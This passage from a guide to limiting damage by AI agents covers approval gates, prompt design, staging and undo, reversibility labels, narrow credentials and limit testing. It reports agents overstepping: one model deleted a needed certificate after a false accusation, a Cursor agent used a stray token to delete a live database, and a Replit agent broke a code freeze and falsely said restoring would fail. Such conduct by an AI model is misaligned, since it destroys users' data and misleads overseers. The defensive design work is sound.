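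*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) tests whether a gate of this kind stops agents from destroying correct work that somebody has wrongly blamed for a fault. In one of its 365 tasks, a manager claims that a website's security certificate is causing errors. One model, GPT-5.6-Sol, recognised that no replacement existed and that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway.

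The gate blocks destructive calls, such as deletions and rollbacks, unless the user confirms a second time or the agent cites new evidence that someone can check in the files. Across two models and four harnesses, the gate cut the share of runs that damaged correct work from 41.9% to 11.9%.

A written instruction to produce evidence before undoing verified work did almost as well, with damage in 13.2% of runs. A gate that activated only when the agent seemed to be giving in to the accusation did slightly better, at 10.8%. The instruction is the easiest of the three to implement, but an agent can ignore it, and may do so more often in other work or with other models.

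All the accusations in these tests were false, so the researchers did not measure how often the gate would delay an agent that was right to undo something. That delay is the gate's main drawback. In the shop, a gate on deletions would also delay a customer's legitimate request to erase an account. Allowing an action through the gate when evidence supports it reduces these delays, because the harness can check some evidence itself, such as a matching request from the account's own email address.

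#### Checks during a long job

Long jobs also need a few user checks before the end, even if every step is reversible, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places these checks to minimise the total time a user spends confirming, finding errors, correcting them and redoing work. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time with checks along the way than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred having the checks along the way.

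The model minimises time rather than harm, so a designer has to add a check before any step that can't be undone. If the agent is emailing 500 customers about a recall, the check belongs between drawing up the list and sending the first message.

### What a prompt should show

A reviewer can judge an action only by what the prompt displays. The prompt "Allow the agent to issue a refund?" doesn't show that an extra zero turned $18 into $180. A better one would read: "Refund $180 on order 4417. The customer paid $18. The shop cannot recall the money once sent." The harness should look up these figures itself, because an agent that misread the amount will also describe it wrongly. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested 15 language models as approvers. They caught 30% of attacks when the prompt used the agent's own description and 98% when it was drawn from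 the actual tool call, although they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks.

#### The effects of a command

Even the exact call may not reveal its effect. The command "make clean" normally removes temporary files, but it deletes whatever the project's build file lists, which could include the source code. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) created 102 tasks in which a command secretly destroyed a file, and paired each with a harmless version that used the same command. Their harness ran each command in an isolated container and gave a language model a short report of what had changed.

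With the report, the model blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and refused only 1.0% of the harmless twins. Without it, the same model refused 61.8% of the twins. It refused the same share when the report was replaced with a model's prediction of the effects, based on the command and the files the command used. This is strong evidence that showing observed effects to an automated reviewer can prevent false alarms, but the study did not test people.

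#### The combined result of several steps

Sometimes the harm comes from a combination of steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called "report" and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

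They had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one kind of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The call, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
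| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the combined effect, for example "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", seemed to help further, but with 20 people per group, the difference between the last two rows of the table could be due to chance. Stating the combined effect made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt.

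More detailed prompts catch more mistakes, but they take longer to read and make people more cautious. In the shop's price-change example, replacing the short description with the fullest prompt would prevent another $1.54 of expected loss per change. It would also cost about 28 cents in reading time and $1.17 in extra false alarms, so the shop would barely break even. If the potential loss were $50,000, the fullest prompt would prevent another $15.40 of expected loss per change at the same cost. Detailed prompts are therefore best for the few actions with the most at stake.

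The volunteers caught between 45% and 76% of the unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did, probably because half the requests shown to the volunteers were unsafe. Yan's participants, who also saw a high share of bad requests, did better than the testers too. Someone who sees one bad request in 1,000 will be less alert, so 13.6% is the more cautious figure to use when planning for rare errors.

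#### Length and answers

A prompt also has to be short enough to read, unlike the box of 711 warnings that Citigroup's trader dismissed with only 18 lines visible. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes further recommendations based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Prompts should make clear whether the user can reverse the action. They should also let the user choose between refusing one action and refusing the whole approach, because an agent that is only refused one command may try another with the same effect.

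Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because people may approve out of fatigue or time pressure. If an employee has approved 40 refunds in a row, the harness should not stop asking for confirmation on that basis alone. The designer should first check those 40 refunds. If they were all correct, the threshold is probably too low, and if some were wrong, the prompts are not catching mistakes.

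### Allow, ask or forbid

Asking is only one of three options, and for the largest losses it is often the wrong one. The harness could also let the action run or forbid it, leaving an employee to do the work. Suppose that costs the shop $6 each time and the employee does not make the agent's error. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, and leaving false alarms aside, the average cost per action is:

| Possible loss | Allow | Ask a reviewer who catches 13.6% | Ask a reviewer who catches 89% | Forbid |
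|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $0.50 | $1.43 | $1.06 | $6 |
| $5,000 | $5.00 | $5.32 | $1.55 | $6 |
| $50,000 | $50.00 | $44.20 | $6.50 | $6 |

If the possible loss is $500, the shop should let the action run without confirmation. If it is $5,000, the shop should ask the good reviewer but not the poor one. If it is $50,000, forbidding the action is cheapest even when the good reviewer is available, and it is the only choice that rules out the loss.

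Some actions have no legitimate use in the agent's job, so forbidding them doesn't make the agent less useful. The shop's agent, for example, never needs to send the full customer list to an outside address. A confirmation prompt could only give a tired employee the chance to approve it. The harness should refuse such actions without asking, as the "never" rules did in Yan's study.

Claude Code has a category like this for sending code or passwords to outsiders. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. But a model still determines whether an action belongs in the category, so it could miss an unusual case. A fixed rule is more reliable where the harness can recognise the action exactly. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, who block the most dangerous commands in their settings and leave the rest to the automated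 reviewer. One of them also returns to approving actions personally when the work affects other teams.

In the shop, the agent could issue refunds within the existing caps without asking, and refunds above $200 would go to an employee, who would see the amounts and the reason. Based on the earlier figures, this would produce 16 prompts a month, far fewer per day than it took for the testers' attention to fade. The delete tool would either be removed or require approval for every use, and the agent would have no way to export the customer list.

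The designer also has to decide what happens when nobody answers a confirmation request. Claude Code stops an unattended session after too many blocked actions, because there is no user to ask. The shop's harness should treat silence as a refusal, since approving requests automatically after an hour would give no protection overnight. A refund still waiting in the morning needs the same fresh check as a call queued during a stop.

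## Holding changes back and undoing them

A confirmation prompt is meant to catch a bad action before it runs. The harness can instead let the agent act but keep the effect reversible, so that the only consequence of a mistake is the work of undoing it.

### What a reversible mistake costs

Suppose that undoing an action costs *u*, and that the action does at most *d* of damage per hour while it stands. If someone undoes it within *t* hours, then:

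harm ≤ *u* + *d* × *t*

Suppose the agent wrongly cuts the price of the $900 laptop by 10%. The shop sells two an hour, so it loses $180 an hour. An employee notices after three hours and spends five minutes, or $5 of working time, restoring the price. The shop loses $180 × 3 + $5 = $545 in total. If all 20 laptops had sold at the lower price, it would have lost $1,800.

The smaller figure can replace *h* in the loss budget only if *u*, *d* and *t* are upper limits, and two sales an hour is an average. If a bargain website lists the laptop, all 20 could sell in ten minutes, and restoring the price would save nothing. The shop could prevent this by selling at most four laptops at a new price until an employee confirms the price. The loss would then be at most $360 plus the $5, however fast the laptops sold.

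It also matters whether the undo is certain to work. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) distinguishes the lowest possible cost of a reversal from the cost of a guaranteed one. Only the guaranteed cost can be used to bound harm. In the paper's example, each step a shopping agent takes costs 1, except returning an item, which costs 10. The agent can always undo adding an item to the cart at a cost of 1. Once it has ordered the item and the seller has shipped it, getting back to a full cart takes a return, a new search and a new addition, which cost at least 12 in total. But the item may become unavailable each time the agent tries to add it, forcing another search, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit.

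### Five devices

The devices differ most in what happens when nobody notices the mistake:

| Device | Example in the shop | If nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Staging | New prices stay in a draft until an employee publishes them | The employee may publish the mistake |
| Delayed execution | Emails wait 15 minutes before they leave | The email goes out |
| Snapshot | The harness saves a copy of the product list before each job | The mistake stays, and the copy eventually expires |
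| Soft deletion | A deleted record disappears from view, but the shop keeps it for 30 days | The record is gone after 30 days |
| Compensating action | The shop refunds a customer it wrongly charged | The customer stays out of pocket |

Staging gives the firmest bound, because a staged change has no effect until someone accepts it. A delay gives a weaker bound, but it suits work that has to continue when nobody is available. Soft deletion takes only extra storage, but the shop still needs a tool for permanently erasing a customer's data when the law requires it, and the agent should not have access to that tool.

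Staging and delay can also cover effects outside the shop, but only until those effects are released. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that groups an agent's tool calls into transactions and holds their outside effects until the whole group passes a check. If the check fails, the system discards the local changes and never releases the outside effects. Once it releases an effect, it can only record or compensate for it.

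The order of steps matters when some of them cannot be undone. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of an agent booking a trip. The agent can get a refund on the flight hold and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it cannot recall the confirmation email. It should send the email only after both bookings are settled.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) argue in *Revisable by Design* that once an action has run, a better planner cannot avoid the work of compensating for it, because that work depends on the tools. A designer can reduce it by adding a cancel operation to a tool or by moving irreversible steps later. They also tested how far back an agent should go when a user changes the request halfway through a job. Undoing only as far as the first conflicting step gave about the same quality as undoing everything and starting again (3.07 against 3.17 out of 5), but discarded 0.8 finished steps per run instead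 of 11.4. The tools were simulated, but the result is still a reason to make each step separately reversible instead of saving one copy of the state at the start.

Compensation needs the most preparation. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns against asking a language model to find the compensating operation for each tool, since the model may invent one. The designer can instead record the right operation in advance.

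A compensating action can also run twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated business services that sometimes carried out a request but lost the reply. The agents completed 84% of runs when nothing failed. After a lost reply, they recovered in only 47% of the runs that they could otherwise complete. Retrying duplicated the effect in 53% of runs. Attaching a unique key to every request reduced this only to 45%, because just three of the 12 workflows used a service that recognised keys. Those three had no duplicates. The main tests used two small open models. Stronger agents may recover more often, but they cannot make a service recognise keys. Before relying on refunds as a remedy, the shop should check that its payment provider recognises them.

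### A filesystem that stages every change

YoloFS is the filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built after studying public reports of agents damaging files. It combines staging with snapshots:

1. The harness runs each of the agent's commands inside YoloFS, which sits between the agent and the real files. Any program that the command starts is inside it too.
2. When a command changes a file, YoloFS changes a copy. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS only hides it. The agent sees the files as if the changes were real.
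3. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
4. If something looks wrong, the agent can go back to any earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes as well, so the agent can return to them if going back was the mistake.
5. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and applies them to the real files, discards them or leaves them staged. The agent can't make this decision.

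Undo doesn't help when an agent reads a secret, so YoloFS controls access to sensitive files in advance. If a command tries to open a file whose rule is "ask", YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user. If nobody answers in time, it denies access. The user can turn an answer into a lasting rule for that file or folder, which applies to every command.

Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Code with and without YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a program meant to check the code for errors also deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the remaining one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks without being told to look for it.

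In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent took for normal behavior. The real files were intact because the changes were only staged, but the study did not test whether users would have rejected the changes. A user who approves the final list as carelessly as most of Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands would lose the protection that staging provides. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the damage was easy to spot. Two wrong deletions in a list of 500 changed files would be much harder to see.

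On 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting one file, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, it interrupted the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9, and never for changes inside the project folder, because the user could still undo everything there. These figures exclude the time the user spends on the final review. Codex did about as well (100% success and 0.4 interruptions per task) by running commands in a sandbox and asking the user only when a command had to leave it. In the 11 destructive tasks, though, its prompts showed the command but not the hidden damage.

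YoloFS also barely slowed the computer. Reading and writing large files took about as long as on an ordinary filesystem, and applying changes to more than 100,000 files added 3.5 seconds.

### How far this extends beyond files

Zhong and colleagues suggest that databases, web applications and other systems could use the same approach, but they tested only files. Files suit it unusually well because one program can monitor every change, old versions take little storage, and usually nobody else needs the new version until the user accepts it.

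Some of the shop's work is similar. The agent can prepare 200 new prices as a draft, and an employee can publish them together. But a customer receives no money while a refund is staged. If the agent stages an order to a supplier, it can't learn whether the supplier has the goods, so it has to stop or guess. Staging therefore interferes little with work inside one system, but much more with work whose next step depends on somebody outside it.

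Restricting an agent to safe tools can make it less capable, even at work on files. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) gave an agent only tools whose effects the harness could undo or had limited in advance. On 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the share that the agent solved within three attempts fell from 41.7% to 27.0%. The restricted agent had no shell, because the harness could not undo everything a shell command might do. YoloFS keeps the shell and stages its effects on files, which probably explains much of why it hindered its agent less, although its routine tasks were also far simpler. To keep an agent capable, it seems better to make a powerful tool's effects reversible than to remove the tool.

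Undoing mistakes is harder still for agents that work through a screen. The owner of a live website seldom lets a visitor reset it, so the agent has to reverse its own actions. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested agents placed in a wrong state and found that they rarely returned to an earlier one on their own. Because a screen can look restored while a hidden setting is still wrong, the study checked each recovery by repeating the rest of the task to see whether it still worked. A separate recovery step with an explicit target raised the success rate more than tenfold, but recovery still often failed, and a poor attempt could make things worse. A bound on harm should therefore not depend on an agent's ability to undo its own mistakes.

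### Labelling tools by reversibility

A designer could label each tool by how far its effects can be undone, and ask for approval accordingly. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, define five classes for this:

| Class | Example in the shop | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Count the mugs in stock | Act |
| R1, restorable | Edit a draft product page, with the old version saved | Act, then tell the user |
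| R2, compensable | Book a courier that charges a small cancellation fee | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Change an employee's access rights | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Email a customer | Never act alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if someone has saved the complete earlier state, whoever acts can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Changing the laptop's price meets the first two requirements, but it fails the third as soon as a customer sees the wrong price.

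Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that offer tools to agents, and classed 115 of them (21%) as irreversible. Those 115 make up 57% of the 203 tools that have any effect. This is compatible with Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, because agents can call harmless tools far more often than the rest.

The labels are only drafts, written with AI help. Sufi later rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions, and agreed with the draft on 75. The new rating was stricter for 67 and more lenient for six. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether an outsider might see a change or who could reverse it. An organization needs to settle those questions for its own systems before using such labels.

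#### Finer classes did not reduce prompts

The researchers then applied several approval rules to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 1,209 ordinary runs, they counted how often the agent would have had to ask the user for approval under each rule. In the other 949, someone had planted malicious instructions, and the researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 of those runs.

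| Rule | Prompts in ordinary runs | Harmful actions stopped for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about severe actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Ask about every change | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Use the five classes and watch for leaks | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |
| The same, with files saved before some edits | 1,903 | 29 of 29 |

Using the five classes led to nine more prompts than asking about every change. It also stopped 11 more harmful actions, but only because this version treated opening a web page as a possible way to leak data. When opening a page was counted as ordinary reading, the classes stopped 18 harmful actions, the same number as asking about every change.

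Saving files first removed only one prompt from the ordinary runs because few of the recorded actions qualified. Of the 59 recorded additions to files, 15 met the conditions for exact restoration, and 14 of those were in the runs with planted instructions. A label can remove a prompt only if the action is already reversible, whereas YoloFS cut interruptions by making ordinary file changes reversible.

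The replay could not show how an agent or a user would have reacted to a prompt. Waghmare and Sufi say their results don't establish that the labels are correct or that using them reduces harm in practice.

### When a restored snapshot destroys later work

Going back to a snapshot also removes whatever other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's edit change a file, made a later legitimate edit, and then tried three ways of undoing the first. They repeated each case with four versions of the file and got the same result every time:

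| Later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Works | Works | Works |
| In another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Stops and changes nothing | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erases the later edit | Stops and changes nothing | Stops and changes nothing |

Undoing an agent's change to a database could also destroy someone else's later work. In one test, the agent created a table and somebody later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the new row. A check that compares the database only with the earlier copy would report a perfect recovery. In a case involving Git, which programmers use to keep versions of their code, a colleague saved a change after the agent had saved one. Undoing "the last change" then removed the colleague's change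 from the current history and kept the agent's.

Like a safe retry, a safer undo first checks that the current value is the expected one. If a manager has since changed the laptop's price to $850, "change the price from $810 back to $900" does nothing, and a person can decide which price to use. In the database tests, this kind of conditional undo preserved every later change.

The tests were small, and the researchers chose them to probe particular claims, so the results don't show how often undo fails. In every test, the later edit was complete before the undo began. The tests therefore didn't cover two people changing a file at the same moment, which could cause further trouble.

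Staging creates a similar risk when the user accepts the changes. YoloFS replaces the real file with the staged version, which could overwrite an edit that a colleague made while the changes were staged. Zhong and colleagues leave such conflicts to other tools. Conflicts become more likely the longer changes stay staged, so the shop should review drafts daily rather than monthly.

### What undo cannot reach

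Some harm remains even when the shop can reverse the action itself. Putting the words "contains nuts" back on a product page takes a second, but it doesn't help a customer who has already eaten the food. Three kinds of effect are especially hard to reverse:

- **Disclosures.** The shop can delete a public post, but not what people remember or copied from it. It can replace a leaked password, but it can't give a customer a new home address.
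- **Payments to strangers.** The shop can ask for the money back, but the recipient may refuse or have spent it.
- **Physical damage.** A robot can put a cup back on the table, but not a broken one.

For these, the harness has to act beforehand, with a cap, a delay or a refusal.

A harmful action can also destroy the means of undoing it. At the software company PocketOS, an agent deleted a storage volume that held both the data and its backups. A coding agent can likewise delete a project's Git history, which sits in an ordinary folder beside the code. Git also doesn't protect files outside the project or files that the user has told it to ignore, which often include passwords and settings. Backups should therefore be stored where the agent's login can't delete or overwrite them, and kept for longer than a mistake can go unnoticed.

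Researchers have paid little attention to recovery of any kind. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works relevant to agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 with any way of rolling something back, the fewest for any stage the survey examined. Those 27 include systems that only correct an agent's own memory or reverse part of a job. Undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment, was rarer still. The survey covers published work rather than products, so some companies may have better tools than it suggests.

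Restoring an agent's memory can even cause new harm, because it doesn't undo what the agent has done in the outside world. If the shop's agent pays a supplier at noon and the harness restores the agent to its state at 11:30, its memory no longer includes the payment, and it may pay again. The harness should keep its record of payments where a restore can't roll it back, and check it before making a payment.

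## Enforcing the limits and testing them

A limit bounds harm only if the agent cannot override it and it covers every way the agent could cause that harm. An instruction doesn't bound harm, because the model can break it. Clear instructions make errors rarer, but they don't limit how bad the worst one can be. The agent can't override a $200 spending cap enforced in the harness, but it can still spend more than $200 if it can also reach the payment provider directly.

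### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. According to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. When a login there didn't match, the agent set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. To do that, it needed a token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove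 web domains, without knowing that it could also be used to delete volumes.

A single web request then deleted the volume that held the live database, along with the volume's backups. It took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. Crane spent the next day helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers were arriving to collect cars.

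Railway recovered the data, as Crane confirmed in a message of 27 April reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), the recovery took about an hour once Railway's chief executive stepped in, because the company kept disaster backups on separate storage. More than 30 hours after the deletion, however, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. In *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, Chandler (2026) reports a spokesperson's explanation that much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought somebody was already working on the request. Estimates of recovery time therefore have to include how long it takes to reach someone who can restore the data.

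When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user asks for them. A model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence of why it acted, but the rule was evidently in its instructions and did not prevent the deletion.

### A code freeze made of words

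In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* says the agent received repeated instructions to stop making changes, including eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit had no setting that enforced a freeze.

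The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Fortune, the agent told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version would not work. Lemkin tried it and got the data back. The app's development and live versions shared a single database, so any mistake the agent made during development could damage live data.

### Which limits would have held

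| Limit | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the agent | In place, but failed | In place, but failed |
| Block on known delete commands | Probably not, because the deletion was a web request | Only if it recognised the commands the agent used |
| Cap of one deletion a day | No, because one was enough | Probably not |
| Login that works only on test data | Yes, if the agent could find no other | Yes, but the app first needed a separate test database |
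| Deletion that takes effect after 48 hours | Yes, since Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes | Yes, if it also covered deleted records |
| Backup beyond the agent's reach | Yes, but only after about three days | Yes, once Lemkin tried to restore it |

Crane proposes that before a volume is deleted, a person should have to type its name or approve the deletion by text message or email. An agent could type the name itself, so that check wouldn't stop it. Approval by text message would prevent a mistaken deletion, provided that the agent couldn't read the phone's messages and the person paid attention to the request.

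Railway already had the 48-hour delay, but only for people who deleted a volume through its website. In Railway's response to the accident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent's request took an older route without the delay. Railway then added the delay to that route.

Railway users could still lose data in other ways. In May 2026, a user asked on Railway's help forum to get a lost database back (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*). The reply said that the grace period covered deleting a volume, but indicated that it did not cover wiping one. Another user, docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, had lost data to a database command that removes a whole group of tables but leaves the volume in place. An early reply said Railway could do nothing unless the user had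 made or enabled backups. Deleting the volume, wiping it and emptying the database inside it all destroy the same records, so delaying only one of them doesn't bound the loss.

Replit went further and separated the development database from the live one. Replit's *Development and production* now states that the agent cannot modify the live database and reads live data through a read-only copy. This limit would have prevented the accident whatever the agent's instructions were. The agent can still affect the live database indirectly, because publishing an app applies any changes the agent made to the structure of the development database. If the agent removes a column there, publishing can remove the same column and its data from the live database. Replit flags such changes and waits for the user's approval, so protection against them depends on the user reviewing them carefully.

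Replit also promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze. A freeze would hold if the database and the publishing system rejected every change until a person lifted the freeze with a login that the agent doesn't have.

### Narrow credentials

A credential is a password, key or token that gives access to a system. A narrow credential limits what its holder can do, with which data, and for how long. The shop's agent might have a database login that can read orders and update prices but not delete anything, and that expires when the session ends.

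Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane says that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab says that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but admits that its website didn't make the right choice obvious. These options limit where a token works, but Crane wanted to limit what it could do. A token limited to the staging environment would have blocked the deletion. But if the domains belonged to the live service, Crane would have needed a token for the live environment, which might still have let the agent delete the database.

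Some services don't offer narrow credentials. Datta (2026) warns in *Railway's security incident* that anyone with the password to a Prisma Postgres database can read and write all of it, because the password can't be limited to certain tables or made read-only. In that case, the harness should hold the password, hide it from the agent, and give the agent only specific tools, such as "look up an order" and "set a price".

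Railway now recommends a similar arrangement for agents, with short-lived tokens that are not saved on the user's computer and a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse any tool in the set, so the designer still has to work out the most harmful call each tool accepts. Abdelwahab's conclusion that this arrangement makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

### Limits on effects

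The agent at PocketOS deleted the database with the same general command that programmers use to fetch a web page. A harness that searched commands for the word "delete" might have caught this one, but to catch them all it would need to recognise every service's name for every destructive operation. Checks on the wording of commands were a common point of failure in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

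A limit is more reliable when it is placed where the effect happens, since every route ends there. The database can reject deletions, the payment provider can reject refunds above $200, and the storage service can delay every kind of erasure. SecureWorld suggests asking each supplier which parts of its system lack safety checks.

If the supplier offers no such limit, the designer can build a single gateway. Many of the trading firms the FCA reviewed run their pre-trade checks on an internal server that every order has to pass through, so an order that breaches a limit cannot leave the firm. The shop can do the same by blocking the agent's computer from connecting to anything except the harness. Otherwise, an agent that finds a payment key in an old file can use it to send refunds without going through the harness.

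### Limits the agent cannot change

If the $200 cap is stored in a file that the agent can edit, it is only a soft limit. The designer should keep the limits, the harness code and the log where the agent's login can't change them. The agent also shouldn't be able to create new credentials, since it could use them to give itself wider access.

People sometimes need to change limits, and a record of those changes helps explain later accidents. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the legal text of RTS 6, requires trading firms to record when they made each material change to their trading software, what it was, who made it and who approved it. The shop can record the same four facts for every change to a limit.

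Agents sometimes look for another route when a harness blocks an action, so the harness should also give them a legitimate next step, such as passing the claim to an employee.

### Testing the limits

Trading firms have to test their programs in an environment separate from the one that handles real orders. The shop likewise needs a test copy with invented customers and a payment system that moves no money. The test copy's credentials must not work on the live shop, or a test could repeat the PocketOS accident.

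#### Replaying past actions

The designer can first run the new limits in logging mode, where the harness records what each limit would have refused but blocks nothing. Suppose the shop replays 1,200 refunds from the past three months, and the $200 cap flags 48 of them. An employee reviews those 48 and finds that 46 were correct and two were errors. The cap would have delayed 46 correct refunds to catch two errors, and the owner can decide whether that is worthwhile before enforcing it.

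The replay has to use the facts as they stood when the agent attempted each action. To test a limit based on the price paid, it needs the price on that order, and to test a rate limit, it needs the original timing. The log should also include actions that older limits blocked, as ROSClaw's did, because otherwise the worst attempts will be missing. Even a complete log can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, so the designer also needs live runs in the test copy.

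#### Planting slips of known size

Past actions may contain few serious errors, so the tester adds some deliberately. Useful ones are a wrong unit (such as cents read as dollars), an extra zero, a repeated call and an empty filter. For example, an agent that means to change the price of one mug might leave the filter blank and change the price of every product.

The tester can alter a call after the agent has sent it, which tests the limit itself and gives the same result every time. Or the tester can alter what the agent reads, for instance by supplying a price list in cents. This also tests whether the agent notices the error and what it does after a refusal, but the result may differ between runs, so it needs many more trials. After *n* trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*, so an agent that meets 100 refusals and never gets round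 one could still have a true rate of getting round them as high as about 3%.

Tests should include values at the edge of a limit. If the cap is $200, the harness should accept $200.00 and reject $200.01, a negative amount, and a missing amount. FINRA similarly advises brokers to check that a hard block triggers when an order breaches its threshold, and that the threshold would stop errors in different situations, such as a large order for a rarely traded stock.

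An employee can run some tests without the agent by collecting every credential on the agent's computer and using each one to attempt every forbidden effect in the test copy. If Crane had tried to delete a spare volume with the domain token, the volume would have disappeared, and PocketOS would have known that the token could delete volumes.

#### Comparing runs with and without each limit

The tester should measure losses and completed work in the same runs, because a harness that refuses every action prevents all losses but gets no work done. The safe-success rate for robots serves the same purpose.

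The following numbers are invented. The shop's agent receives 200 ordinary jobs, and the tester plants five slips. Four of them involve refunds on separate orders, each for four mugs costing $72 in total:

- A refund of $1,800 instead of $18, which is $1,782 too much
- A refund of $180 instead of $18, which is $162 too much
- A refund of $60 instead of $6 for a late delivery, which is $54 too much
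- A refund of $18 sent three times, which is $36 too much
- A 10% price cut for one mug that applies to everything, which costs $600 because the shop sells other goods normally worth $6,000 before anyone notices

The harness has four limits. It caps each refund at $200, caps the total refunded on an order at the price paid, gives each refund request a unique key, and allows a price change to affect at most five products. The tester runs the same jobs with every limit on, with none, and with each one switched off in turn:

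| Limits switched on | Loss from planted slips | Ordinary jobs completed, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,634 | 188 |
| All four | $54 | 178 |
| All except the $200 cap | $54 | 184 |
| All except the price-paid cap | $216 | 179 |
| All except unique keys | $90 | 178 |
| All except the five-product limit | $654 | 181 |

Together, the limits prevent 98% of the planted loss and stop the agent from completing ten jobs, which go to an employee. The remaining $54 of loss comes from the $60 refund, which is below both caps. Unique keys don't stop the agent from completing any jobs, so the shop should keep them. The five-product limit prevents the most loss of any single limit, but it also blocks three legitimate sales. The agent could prepare those as drafts for an employee to publish.

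Before removing a limit that seems to do nothing, the designer should plant the error that the limit is meant to stop. In this test, the $200 cap accounts for six of the ten lost jobs, and switching it off doesn't increase the loss, because the price-paid cap also blocks the $1,800 refund. But none of the planted errors involved an expensive product. If the tester adds a full refund for a $900 laptop that isn't faulty, the price-paid cap lets it through, and only the $200 cap prevents a $900 loss.

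The dollar totals are useful for comparing sets of limits, but they don't predict losses in the real shop, where an extra zero may be far more common than an empty filter. Small differences in completed jobs can also be due to chance. An agent that completes about 90% of its jobs can easily finish six more or six fewer in a second run of 200. The tester should check the log to see which jobs a limit blocked.

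#### Rehearsing the stop

The shop's worst case depends on how long someone takes to stop the agent, and the shop can measure that time in a rehearsal instead of guessing it. The tester starts a faulty run in the test copy, preferably on a weekend and without warning the staff, and records when somebody notices, when they press stop, and how many actions still go through afterwards.

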